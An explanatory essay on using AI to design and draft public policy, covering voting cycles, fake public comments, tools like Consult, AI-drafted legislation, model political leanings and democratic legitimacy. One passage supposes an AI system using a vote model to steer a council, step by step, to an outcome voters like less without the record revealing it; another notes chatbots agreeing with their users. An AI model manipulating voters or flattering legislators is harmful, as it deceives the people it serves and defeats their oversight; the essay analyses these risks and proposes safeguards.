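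With three options, the order of the votes alone can decide the winner. Suppose three council members have to choose what to do with the revenue from a congestion charge. Option A is better buses, B is road repairs and C is a tax cut. They rank the options as follows:

- Member 1: A, B, C
- Member 2: B, C, A
- Member 3: C, A, B

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. In this *voting cycle*, no option beats both of the others. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order chooses the result.

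| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins. Members who expect this can vote tactically. In the first row, Member 1 can vote for B instead of A, so that B advances and beats C, which she likes least. But if all three members look ahead, each order still produces a different winner, so whoever sets the agenda can still choose the winner.

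In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better way of counting cannot remove the underlying difficulty. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
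- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority votes between pairs of options meet all three conditions, but the council's votes do not produce a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem still allows majority votes to produce one in some cases. If the council were choosing only how high to set a toll, and each member preferred amounts closer to her own ideal, there would be no cycle, and the middle member's ideal would beat every alternative.

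However, public policies usually differ in more than one respect, as congestion charges do in price, hours and boundary. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on such policies, assuming that each voter prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal. Usually no policy can beat all the others. McKelvey proved that when none can, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

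A human chair would struggle to plan such a series, because she would need to know everyone's preferences in detail and invent the right proposal for each step. An AI system with a good vote model and the ability to write thousands of proposals could do this much more easily. The voters would have honestly preferred the winner at every step, so the voting record would not reveal the manipulation. A council could limit this power by fixing the number of votes and the list of options beforehand, and by holding a last vote between the final proposal and the existing policy. That vote would at least prevent a result that the majority liked less than the existing policy.

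In the Democratic AI team's tournament among simulated voters, the liberal egalitarian rule won all its contests, so there was no cycle at the top and the order of the contests could not have changed the result. A cycle was possible under McKelvey's theorem because the rules varied in two respects. The design of the game probably helped to prevent one, because the three tail players had much the same interests, and when a majority of voters agree on everything, their favourite always wins. A city has no such permanent majority on most questions, so its votes may be easier to steer.

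### Machine-written public comments

Governments often ask for written comments before they decide on a rule, and a proposer or its opponents can submit large numbers of comments from invented people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million against it.

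Many of these comments repeated or recombined phrases, which made them easier to detect. Language models can avoid that repetition. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, reported that he had used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to public health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received on the proposal. People who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then informed the officials and withdrew his comments.

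The danger increases if an AI system uses the comments to revise a proposal. Officials might become suspicious when thousands of strangers make the same unusual request, but a system that treats each comment as one person's preference would count them all. Somebody who knew how the system worked could write comments to move the draft in a particular direction.

One defence is to ignore the number of comments and consider only the arguments and evidence in them. A thousand copies of a good point then count no more than one. This suits technical questions, such as whether a proposed toll would delay ambulances, but officials don't learn how many residents object to the toll itself. Machine-written comments could still make the useful ones hard to find, or include plausible evidence that takes time to check.

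Checking that each comment comes from a different resident would make the comment counts more meaningful. It would also discourage people who have reason to fear giving their names from commenting, such as a worker criticising her employer, and exclude some who lack the right documents. The city could have an independent body confirm that a person lives there without telling officials who she is, but residents would then have to trust that body. The check also would not stop a campaign from persuading thousands of real residents to submit text written by a chatbot.

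A city that wants to know what its residents think can instead choose some at random and ask them, as citizens' assemblies do. Outsiders cannot add themselves to the sample, however many comments they write. Those selected may still ask a chatbot to write their answers, so the city may have to interview them in person for important decisions.

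## Whether results from games carry over to government

Most of the evidence that AI can design good rules comes from games, so a city could survey a random sample of residents, get honest answers and still adopt a bad rule. In Democratic AI, four players divided a single fund ten times. The session took at most half an hour, players saw what they had earned in each round, and nobody could dispute the number of coins. A congestion charge affects hundreds of thousands of people and, over many years, changes where some of them live and work. People also argue about whether it has reduced traffic at all.

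### Gaps that data can and cannot close

Part of the difference between the games and government comes from a shortage of data. The Democratic AI players all came from Britain and the United States, and people elsewhere may contribute and vote differently. Researchers could recruit them, or run much larger groups, and train new virtual players on the results.

Delay is harder to overcome. The team trained its virtual players on 4,809 ten-round games. If each round were a tax year, one country would need about 48,000 years to produce as many games, and fifty states that each set their own taxes would need nearly a thousand. Tax records partly make up for this because they cover millions of people, but they only show how people behaved under the taxes their country has had.

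In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that records of past policies can mislead a government about a new one, because people behave differently when their expectations change. Suppose a government has sent households a surprise tax rebate three times, and each time they saved most of it. A system trained on these records would predict that households will also save most of an annual rebate. But people who can count on the money every year may spend it as they spend their wages. The government would find this out only after adopting the annual rebate, because more records of surprise rebates would not show it.

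Data can help settle only some policy disputes. If traffic falls after a city introduces a congestion charge, the cause might be the charge or a rise in petrol prices, and figures from similar cities without a charge would help to tell which. Those figures would not help two residents who agree on every traffic count but disagree about whether quieter streets justify making an office cleaner who drives to work pay an extra four euros a day.

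Governments have mostly given AI narrower jobs than designing a rule: sorting what people have said, or drafting text for a policy that somebody has already chosen. Only a few governments have plans that come close to letting AI choose the policy.

### Sorting what people say

*Consult* is a tool the UK government built to analyse replies to public consultations. The software lists common themes across all the answers to a question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then tags each answer with the themes it contains.

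The UK government reports in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* that the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

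That comparison favours Consult, because it could match either of two human groups, while each human group could match only the other. Suppose a third human group agreed with each of the first two 55% of the time, and all three agreed 40% of the time. The third group would match at least one of the others 70% of the time without being any better than they were.

The government also gives a fairer comparison using the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tag is missing or unnecessary. If Consult tags an answer with themes A and B, and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. By this measure, Consult was about as consistent as the experts, or slightly more so.

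Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), who work for the government unit that built Consult, describe an earlier trial in more detail in *Consult Evaluation*. They tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left its tags unchanged for 60% of answers, and their corrections moved the average theme by only about one place in the rankings. But the reviewers saw Consult's tags before choosing their own. Accepting a tag takes less effort than noticing a missing one, so they would probably have agreed with Consult less often if they had tagged the answers independently.

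Consult performed worst on views that the list of themes did not cover. Reviewers tagged 793 answers as "Other", while Consult tagged 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this tag, they removed one marking the answer as giving no reason. Some of the reviewers' tags were mistakes or only recorded general disapproval. Still, a resident's unusual objection seems more likely to be left out of the summary than a common complaint.

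The reviewers typically took 23 seconds per answer. At that pace, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400 answers, so the experts on the water review cannot have checked all 50,000 responses this way. After the Scottish trial, the UK government said that it would soon use Consult on major consultations, and that officials would still review the themes and could search the answers but would not read every response.

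Even perfectly sorted, the replies would not measure public opinion. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, reported that 48,345 of its 50,114 responses came through campaigns by four organisations, and only 1,605 through the official website. The commission's experts individually read the long submissions from companies, regulators and charities. An AI system that treated the theme counts as votes would mostly have served the supporters of those four organisations.

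Other governments use AI for paperwork. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that the Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments, and that New Zealand's drafting office has tested it on notes explaining each clause of a bill. People can check this work against the original text, which makes it much safer than using AI to predict how a policy will turn out.

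### From drafting a law to choosing one

In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed the first law known to have come from a chatbot. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, the council member Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for help with an ordinance on replacing water meters. The council passed it unanimously, without knowing where the text came from. The vote shows that politicians found the draft acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the law worked well. Rosário wanted ideas as well as wording, so he was asking for slightly more than drafting.

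The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler announced an office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the country's laws. The office would have links to the courts and public administration, and the forecast is that it would speed up legislation by up to 70%. A system that suggests which laws to change helps to set the agenda. IE University's *AI to draft legislation?* cites Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, who says the country seems to want "some sort of co-legislator". Schneier on Security argues that the extra speed probably wouldn't matter much, because drafting rarely holds up a law and most of the time goes into getting people to agree on its content.

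Albania's project is easier to evaluate. Its government uses AI to bring national law into line with that of the European Union, which it hopes to join, so lawyers can compare each draft with the existing EU text.

Politicians in the United States have used AI to cut regulation. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies, aiming to cut regulation by a third. McQue's article *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* also lists the US Department of Education as a Vulcan client, but the company's chief executive denied this in a comment on the article. In Ohio, which began a similar review in 2020, the former lieutenant governor Jon Husted claims that AI helped remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary rules.

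In both states, elected officials chose the goal and the software helped them reach it. But the amount of regulation is a poor proxy for the burden it imposes or the good it does. A state can get a third of the way to its target by deleting obsolete forms or by deleting safety inspections, and a count of words or rules doesn't distinguish between the two. To know whether the reviews succeeded, the states would have to measure the effects on businesses and on the people the rules protected.

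The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini model to help draft federal rules, according to a ProPublica report that Stokel-Walker cites. Federal agencies have to follow set procedures and give reasons for a rule, and a judge can strike it down if they don't. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that careless use of AI could expose rules to legal challenges on these grounds. Courts check whether an agency met these requirements, but not whether a different rule would have served people better.

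### AI-drafted bills in Congress

In August 2026 several outlets reported that lawyers in the US House of Representatives spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch. The lawyers work for the Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text. The reports stem from a Politico article of 17 August by Owen Dahlkamp, who interviewed eight current and former officials.

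*AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) attributes the comparison to one unnamed person who had advised the office on the technology, though its introduction states it as fact. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to Politico's "sources". The comparison may well be true, but it is one adviser's impression rather than a measurement of anyone's hours.

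Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, told Politico that AI would miss whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A chatbot that chooses the wrong one can change who benefits from the policy. Suppose Congress wants to give families $1,000 towards childcare. A $1,000 credit cuts the tax bill by $1,000 for anyone who owes at least that much. A $1,000 deduction reduces taxable income instead, so it saves $370 for a parent who pays 37% on her last dollar and $120 for one who pays 12%. A grant would also reach families who owe no tax.

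TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that the problem began long before AI. For much of the post-war period, the House's main tax drafter, Ward Hussey, questioned staff about consequences and alternatives before he wrote anything. In the mid-1990s the tax committee began to require legal text before it would consider a proposal, and outside groups sent in more of their own drafts. A member of Congress can now get that text from a chatbot without anyone asking about consequences or alternatives.

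Figures that Warren Burke, the office's head, gave Congress in March 2026 support this view. Stan reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. The office has hired many more lawyers in recent years, but its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22%. Chatbots have added to an already heavy workload.

Staff use AI to prepare for hearings as well as to draft legislation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and whose subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. The choice of witnesses affects which facts members hear, so a chatbot can influence policy before anyone writes a bill.

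### The leanings of a drafting model

When a request leaves a detail open, the model fills it in. A mayor who asks for a "fair" congestion charge may get a draft that exempts low earners, or one that charges everybody the same, and may not notice that the model chose for her.

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences of their own. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) explains their method and applies it to education. The researcher shows a model two outcomes, asks which it would prefer, and accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researcher asks repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and if the model's choice depends on the order, treats this as a sign of indifference.

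He then looks for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The model should choose the first of two outcomes over the second with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The model's preferences are more coherent when the formula predicts more of its choices.

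Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They concluded that language models have "highly concentrated political values", with consistent and biased preferences about which policies governments should adopt.

The method has weaknesses as a test of how a model would draft a law. It forces a choice, even from a model that would otherwise set out both sides or decline to answer. Consistent answers might also reflect what the model has learned about which option people usually call better, and that may not affect a draft that somebody has specified in detail. A direct test would be to give a model the same vague request many times and count how often its drafts resolve each open question one way or another.

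Autenrieth asked GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, 102,960 questions about 144 short descriptions of how an AI might teach. When he sampled sets of three descriptions, the model's preferences were free of cycles 99.78% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses. However, for each of 48 teaching principles, he had written one description that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. Many comparisons therefore had a fairly obvious answer, which would make the model look more coherent.

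His comparison with a panel of education experts is more relevant to policy. The model mostly agreed with the experts when they had a consensus, but departed from them on questions that divided them. One such question was whether an AI should comfort a distressed pupil. Of 17 experts, one wanted it to do so directly, eight wanted it to refer the pupil to a person, and eight thought either could be right, depending on the situation. GPT-5.1 favoured responding to pupils' emotions. If models that draft policy behave similarly, they will take sides on the contested questions that legislatures are meant to debate.

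Some evidence comes from Congress itself. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a blog analysis by Decker, finds that members who adopted AI do not propose different bills. But AI-written speeches are substantially more socially progressive, even after Decker allows for the member's ideology. The finding about speeches depends on correctly identifying which ones AI wrote. If it is right, members have so far kept control of what they propose, but have less control of how they argue for it.

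A model can also have biases unrelated to left and right. The law professor Ryan Calo, whom McQue interviewed, worries that models trained on existing laws will reproduce old approaches when legislators want something new. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, points out that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a member who wants support for her bill will probably get it. A drafting office could look for such biases by requesting the same bill on behalf of opposing parties and checking which details the drafts share.

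### Simulating a policy before adopting it

Governments that cannot wait decades for data might ask a language model what a policy would do. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, with policies against three harms from AI: political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news.

The researchers began with short stories, set about five years in the future, in which AI causes one of these harms. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as teaching pupils to question what they see online. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched for the best packages of remedies with a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly mixes the best packages found so far and makes small random changes. For each package, a language model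 rewrote the stories as if the measures were in force. A model adjusted to match the public's ratings then scored how severe the harm was and how many people it affected in the original and rewritten stories.

The search looks for the package $P$ with the highest value of

$$F(P) = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

where $M$ is the fall in harm, $C$ is the cost as judged by the researchers, who include specialists in law and policy, and $D$ is how much the public wants the measures. The user chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and they make a large difference to what the search recommends.

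| What counts | Average number of measures | Fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

When harm was the only criterion, the search often selected measures that the researchers considered unworkable, such as making it illegal to misrepresent facts with AI. Three well-chosen measures appeared to reduce harm almost as much as eleven.

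Barnett and colleagues state that the method measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction. Suppose a policy package includes lessons in spotting fake videos. The model might write a story in which pupils take the lessons and stop falling for fakes, and most readers would find that future less alarming. Their reaction would not be evidence that the lessons work, because the model invented the success. A remedy that sounds convincing could therefore score well even if it would fail in practice.

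Raters also disagreed widely about how bad the harms were. In the larger set of stories, their average agreement was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model's severity ratings still correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.79) in a test on 18 other stories. More raters could improve this correlation, but that would only make the system better at predicting how people react to a story.

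Democratic AI had a great advantage because its designers wanted to win votes and could ask real players to vote. Barnett and colleagues use stories about possible futures, which researchers cannot observe to check whether manipulation has fallen. They offer their method as a way to find policies worth studying and discussing, and say that it should never replace decision-makers. Used that way, it could save time, but if it became the objective for a system that chooses policy, it would reward good storytelling.

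### The case for AI-written law

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, reply to such worries by pointing to how people write laws now. They cite research which found that the US state legislatures with the fewest resources borrow the most text from other states and from lobbyists. A chatbot could give an unpaid, part-time legislator help with research and drafting that doesn't come from lobbyists. They accept that an AI-written law may aim at the wrong thing or favour one group, but consider these risks not very different from existing ones.

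Congress also needs help. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that Congress's in-house research and audit bodies have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s.

AI can catch mistakes as well as make them. Sanders and Schneier recall that an error in four words nearly brought down the US health-care law in 2015. In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that found a mistake in tax legislation for online casinos. According to Stokel-Walker, the mistake was costing the government about €2 million a month.

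This is a strong argument for using AI to research and check laws, but it supports AI drafting only if somebody has time to review the drafts. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to help legislators write longer, more detailed laws with provisions for many special cases. Someone has to check each case, and the House's lawyers already struggle with the bills they get. Schneier on Security also warns that lobbyists could use AI to produce "microlegislation", loopholes so small that readers miss them until they take effect.

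TaxProf Blog suggests a better use of the technology, in which staff could work through a policy with a chatbot before asking for any legal text, using it to generate the kind of questions Hussey used to ask. This might recover some lost expertise or just produce the same mistakes in more polished form.

This gives little support to letting AI choose policies. A lawyer can find an indisputable error, such as a misplaced word, by reading a statute, but a tax that slowly drives small shops out of business may contain no error that a reader could find.

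### A field trial

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that researchers could give people and language models the same draft bills and compare the errors each finds. A legislature could go further and randomly assign real requests for bills to lawyers working alone, lawyers using AI, or a chatbot whose draft a lawyer then corrects. If the legislature recorded the hours spent on each bill, and reviewers counted errors without knowing how it had been written, the legislature would soon learn whether fixing AI drafts takes longer than writing from scratch.

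Testing whether AI can design a better policy would require a trial across whole towns. Parking charges would suit such a trial because a council can reverse them cheaply and their effects show within months. Suppose 60 towns are assigned by lottery to three groups of 20. The first group adopts a set of charges from an AI search, the second adopts a set that officials have written with the same data and budget, and the third keeps its existing charges for comparison. Before the trial starts, an independent team publishes what it will measure, such as how easily drivers find a space, how much poorer households pay and how shops fare. Residents vote after a year on whether to keep the charges, and again a year later.

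The AI's designers would also publish their predicted vote for every town beforehand. The gap between predicted and actual votes would show how far a model of residents can be trusted outside the laboratory. A separate comparison with the officials' charges would show whether the AI's search had improved on them.

Such a trial could easily miss a modest benefit. If support varies between towns with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a trial with 20 towns in each group would detect a difference of about nine points four times out of five. Detecting a four-point difference as reliably would require nearly 100 towns in each group.

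A clear win would justify trying the method on other local charges. It would be much weaker evidence for using the method on pensions or energy policy, where results take decades to appear and no group of similar countries is willing to be assigned policies by lottery.

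## Who has authority over an institution an AI designed

Suppose AI-designed parking charges win such a trial, and residents vote to keep them in all 20 towns. The result would show that people liked the charges, but it would not settle who may change them, who is responsible when they go wrong, or how a town could get rid of the system that designed them.

### Majority approval and self-government

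In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) describe Democratic AI as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and object to the word "democratic". They argue that finding the most popular rule is only part of democracy, and draw on four thinkers to show what it leaves out.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders for people's votes. Voters choose a government and let it govern, and leaders who want re-election have a reason to govern well. A mayor might introduce an unpopular congestion charge because she expects residents to come round, even though she risks losing her job. A system that maximises today's votes would not propose the charge, and it cannot be voted out. But Schumpeter's theory only partly supports the critics, because he gave the public little say over policy. His model allows a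 mayor to get all her policies from an AI system, provided that voters can remove her.

The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed the role of organised groups, but the four players in the game had no unions, charities or parties. In a city, a hospital workers' union might notice that the toll starts an hour before the first bus, and press the council to change it. A poll could easily miss this, because few residents work early shifts. Sætra and colleagues accept that rich organisations can have too much influence, but think groups are still needed to put people's views into words.

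Followers of Habermas think the better argument should decide, and that people may change their preferences as they hear one another out. An algorithm that adds up people's existing preferences gives them no chance to do so. This criticism applies to the 2022 experiments, in which players could not talk, but it applies less to the Habermas Machine, which lets people criticise a draft and reconsider their views.

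The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks Habermas expects too much of reason. She argues that politics always involves power and conflict, that emotion and identity can have a legitimate place in it, and that some tensions should not be reconciled. Her objection also applies to the Habermas Machine, at least when it searches for a statement that everyone will accept. It also suggests a danger in calling any policy optimal. If a city presents its charge as the best possible compromise, drivers who still oppose it will seem to have misunderstood something, even though they may just want the city to be different.

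These thinkers disagree with one another, and no system could satisfy them all. But none thinks that people govern themselves merely by approving of their rules. Suppose a landlord polls her tenants on every house rule and always adopts the most popular option. Her tenants may be happier than the members of a badly run housing cooperative. But they cannot add their own questions to the polls, stop her from ending the polls, or replace her, while the cooperative's members can do all of this.

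Part of the dispute is about naming. Sætra and colleagues fear that calling AI "democratic" too loosely will lead people to expect less of democracy, and the researchers could address that by renaming their method. The rest of the dispute is about authority, and a new name would not give the landlord's tenants a way to remove her.

### Developing policy and deciding on it

Koster and colleagues argue that AI should develop policies and elected officials should decide on them. They add that people take part well before the final decision. Researchers choose the rival rules, study how the AI's rule works and measure its effects on output and equality. Policymakers then judge whether the AI's rule is safe, workable and fair.

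This answers much of the objection. When a council receives a proposal, the mayor, the unions and public debate keep the roles they had, and governments have long taken proposals from experts. But the answer holds only if officials can check the proposal and can manage without it, and the researchers do not examine either condition.

AI systems can easily produce proposals faster than people can check them. Suppose a city's systems produce 400 proposals a year, 20 of which have a serious fault, and the council votes on all 400. Its staff have time to check only 50 properly. If they choose those 50 at random and catch every fault in them, they can expect to find two or three of the 20 faulty proposals.

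The second condition is easier to overlook. The council's right to reject the AI's schedule is only as useful as its best alternative. Suppose the city has dismissed the people who used to set its tolls, and its old software no longer runs. If the council votes down the new schedule, the city will have no tolls at all, so the council passes schedules it dislikes. Voters who face a single proposal and a bad fallback have the same problem, but here it can arise without anyone planning it.

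An outsider cannot tell from the voting record whether these conditions hold. A council may approve every proposal because the system is excellent or because its members have stopped reading the proposals. An independent auditor could test the review process by secretly adding a few proposals with known faults and counting how many the staff catch.

### A defence of rule by machine

Sætra, one of the critics who said Democratic AI took democracy too lightly, had two years earlier defended giving AI far more power than Democratic AI's designers proposed. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box", which makes policy from the goals and constraints people give it. Rigorous tests show that the box outperforms human experts, but nobody can find out how it works. Sætra asks whether the society should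 use it.

Sætra argues from three premises: politics should first establish a society's fundamental values, government should then adopt the policies that serve those values best, and AI is better than people at finding these policies in some areas. If all three are true, he concludes, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. He does not claim that current systems are good enough, and says readers can treat his paper as void if the premise about AI's ability is false.

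Sætra then considers whether such a government could be legitimate. People would no longer debate tax brackets, but they could debate what kind of society they want, and more of them might find that debate easy to join. They could not follow the machine's reasoning, but politicians often cannot follow their economists' reasoning either, and people can judge both machines and economists by results. Accountability is harder because ministers answer for civil servants they control, and Sætra concedes that they would not control AI technocrats in the same way. He suggests holding the producers responsible or creating a human council to supervise the machines.

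His defence therefore comes with conditions: people must keep control of society's goals, somebody must monitor the system for bias and other unintended effects, and there must be a backup in case it fails or people want to use it less. He points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour stopped working properly.

The argument is weakest where it separates values from methods. As the two invented tax policies showed, a society that agrees to "care about equality" has still not chosen a policy, and people often discover what they meant only when they see one. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, but this makes it hard to say where the machine's authority would stop. Judging institutions by their results is also difficult, because the box's impressive record is only assumed and a new pension system may take 40 years to establish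 one.

In his 2020 paper, Henrik Skaug Sætra's main example of how the public could take part is WeBuildAI, a project in which people affected by a food-donation service helped to design the algorithm that ran it. In 2022, he and his co-authors cited the same project as an example of AI research with too thin an idea of democracy, because it aggregates quantified preferences. The two papers are less contradictory than they seem. A University of Oslo page on his work presents the 2020 argument as a challenge to supporters of human involvement in politics, who may need better arguments for it if it matters. In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that government always mixes technocracy with democracy and advises against going "all out".

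### When the majority gains less than the minority loses

Giving humans the final vote does not protect the people who lose it. Suppose four people vote on a policy that gives three of them 1 each and takes 10 from the fourth. It passes three to one, and the group as a whole is 7 worse off.

This can do harm even if the same person doesn't lose every time. If four such policies pass and each harms a different person, everyone gains 1 three times and loses 10 once. All four people end up 7 worse off, although three of the four supported each policy.

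A system that optimises votes has little reason to avoid policies that benefit some people but impose a large loss on one person. Suppose the loser loses 10, in the units of the Democratic AI voting formula. Each winner votes for the policy with a probability of 80%, the loser almost certainly votes against it, and its expected share of the vote is 60%. If she lost only 2, the share would be 62%. Making her loss five times as large therefore lowers the expected share by less than two percentage points.

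Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumbered the rich one. The rich player also had a protection that many outvoted people lack, because a rule could not do well without her coins. When the rational mechanism neglected her, she stopped contributing and everyone earned less. A disabled resident who has to drive to hospital has no comparable way to make a bad congestion charge fail.

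The researchers mention, without endorsing the idea, that a designer could protect particular groups by adding hard or soft constraints to the objective. Constitutions and legislatures protect groups in other ways. The table compares four remedies on three invented policies.

| Condition for adopting a policy | Three gain 1, one loses 10 | Three gain 4, one loses 10 | Three gain 10, one loses 1 |
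|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Right: nobody may lose more than 5 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weighted objective: gains must exceed twice the losses | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Supermajority: 80% must vote yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Compensation: winners must repay the loser in full | Fails | Passes | Passes |

A right is a limit that no amount of support can override. Real constitutions protect particular things, such as a fair trial, instead of capping everyone's losses. Their wording therefore matters a great deal, and it matters more when a system searches for policies that satisfy it. If the rule is that no one may lose more than 5, the search can push towards policies under which one person loses 4.9. If three other people gain 1 each from such a policy, it still passes, although the group as a whole loses 1.9.

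A weighted objective has no such cutoff, because every extra unit of loss lowers the score. But somebody has to choose how heavily to weight losses. If losses counted the same as gains, the second policy would pass with a net gain of 2. The city also has to measure losses on a common scale, and people have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

A supermajority requirement avoids the need to measure losses, since officials only have to count votes. But a vote count doesn't distinguish a ruinous loss from a trivial one, so the requirement blocks the third policy, which leaves one person only slightly worse off. An 80% threshold also doesn't protect a minority of 10%. Supermajority requirements also favour whatever rule is already in force, however unfair. Stockholm's congestion charge won 53% of the vote, so even a two-thirds requirement would have ended it.

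Compensation requires the winners to pay the loser out of their gains. Under the first policy, the winners gain only 3, so they cannot cover a loss of 10. Under the second, they gain 12, so they can pay the loser 10 and share the remaining 2. Compensation is the only remedy that allows the second policy and leaves nobody worse off. It fails when the city cannot identify who lost, or when money cannot replace what they lost, such as the right to vote.

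A city could reasonably use rights to prevent losses that no majority should be able to impose, and compensation to cover ordinary financial losses. It would have to choose these protections before the search began, and make them harder to change than the policies themselves so that the three winners couldn't vote to remove them.

### Control before the final vote

The first decision that shapes an AI-designed policy is the choice of objective, which is made long before anybody votes on the policy. In Democratic AI, the researchers chose to maximise votes, and they also chose the formula that predicted those votes. Social Environment Design proposes putting the objective to a vote, which a city could do if it also showed people some of the policies that each objective would produce.

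Koster and colleagues count the choice of rival policies as a form of human control, because voters can choose only among the policies on offer. But that control belongs to whoever selects the rivals. In a city, that would probably be the officials who commissioned the system, unless others could add options to the ballot.

Somebody also has to decide whom to consult. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing stakeholders carefully, or using machine learning to help select representatives without bias. No selection method can settle who is entitled to be in the pool, such as whether a commuter should have a vote on another town's roads. That decision can change the result, as the suburban votes on Stockholm's congestion charge showed.

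The choice of model is the least visible of these decisions. Sætra notes that putting AI in power also puts its makers in power to some extent, and that most of them aim to make a profit. The 2022 critique warns that companies with the data, computing power and expertise could become so powerful that "oligarchic" would describe the system better than "democratic". A council could ask a second supplier to repeat the search with the same objective and data. If the two searches recommended very different charges, the recommendation would depend partly on the choice of model and not only on what the council had decided.

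### Giving up power for legibility

People can contest a rule only if they can read it. To make their system, HCRM, easier to read, the Democratic AI team deliberately gave it no memory, which also made it weaker. Unlike the human referees, HCRM could not reward a player for improving or penalise a player for an early betrayal. But the team could draw its behaviour as a chart, with the head player's contribution on one axis, the tail players' on the other, and colour showing the head player's share of the fund.

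The lack of memory also protected privacy, because the rule could not keep a record of any individual. Koster and colleagues do not report how many votes HCRM lost by having no memory, since they did not compare it with a version that had memory. Players in the later game with a shared pool preferred a simple written rule to a planner that earned them more, so people may accept a somewhat worse result to have a rule they can understand.

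The chart simplifies the rule, which takes in four separate contributions, by averaging those of the three tail players. A tail player who contributed much less than the other two could not read her share from the chart. People's sense of transparency is also an unreliable guide. In the questions after the vote, players rated HCRM as more transparent or predictable than strict egalitarian division, although no rule could be simpler than an equal split.

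If officials can summarise the tolls a network sets in a one-page table, the city council should enact the table instead of the network. The table may work less well than the network did, so it would need its own test. But a resident could look up what she owes, and a court could rule on it.

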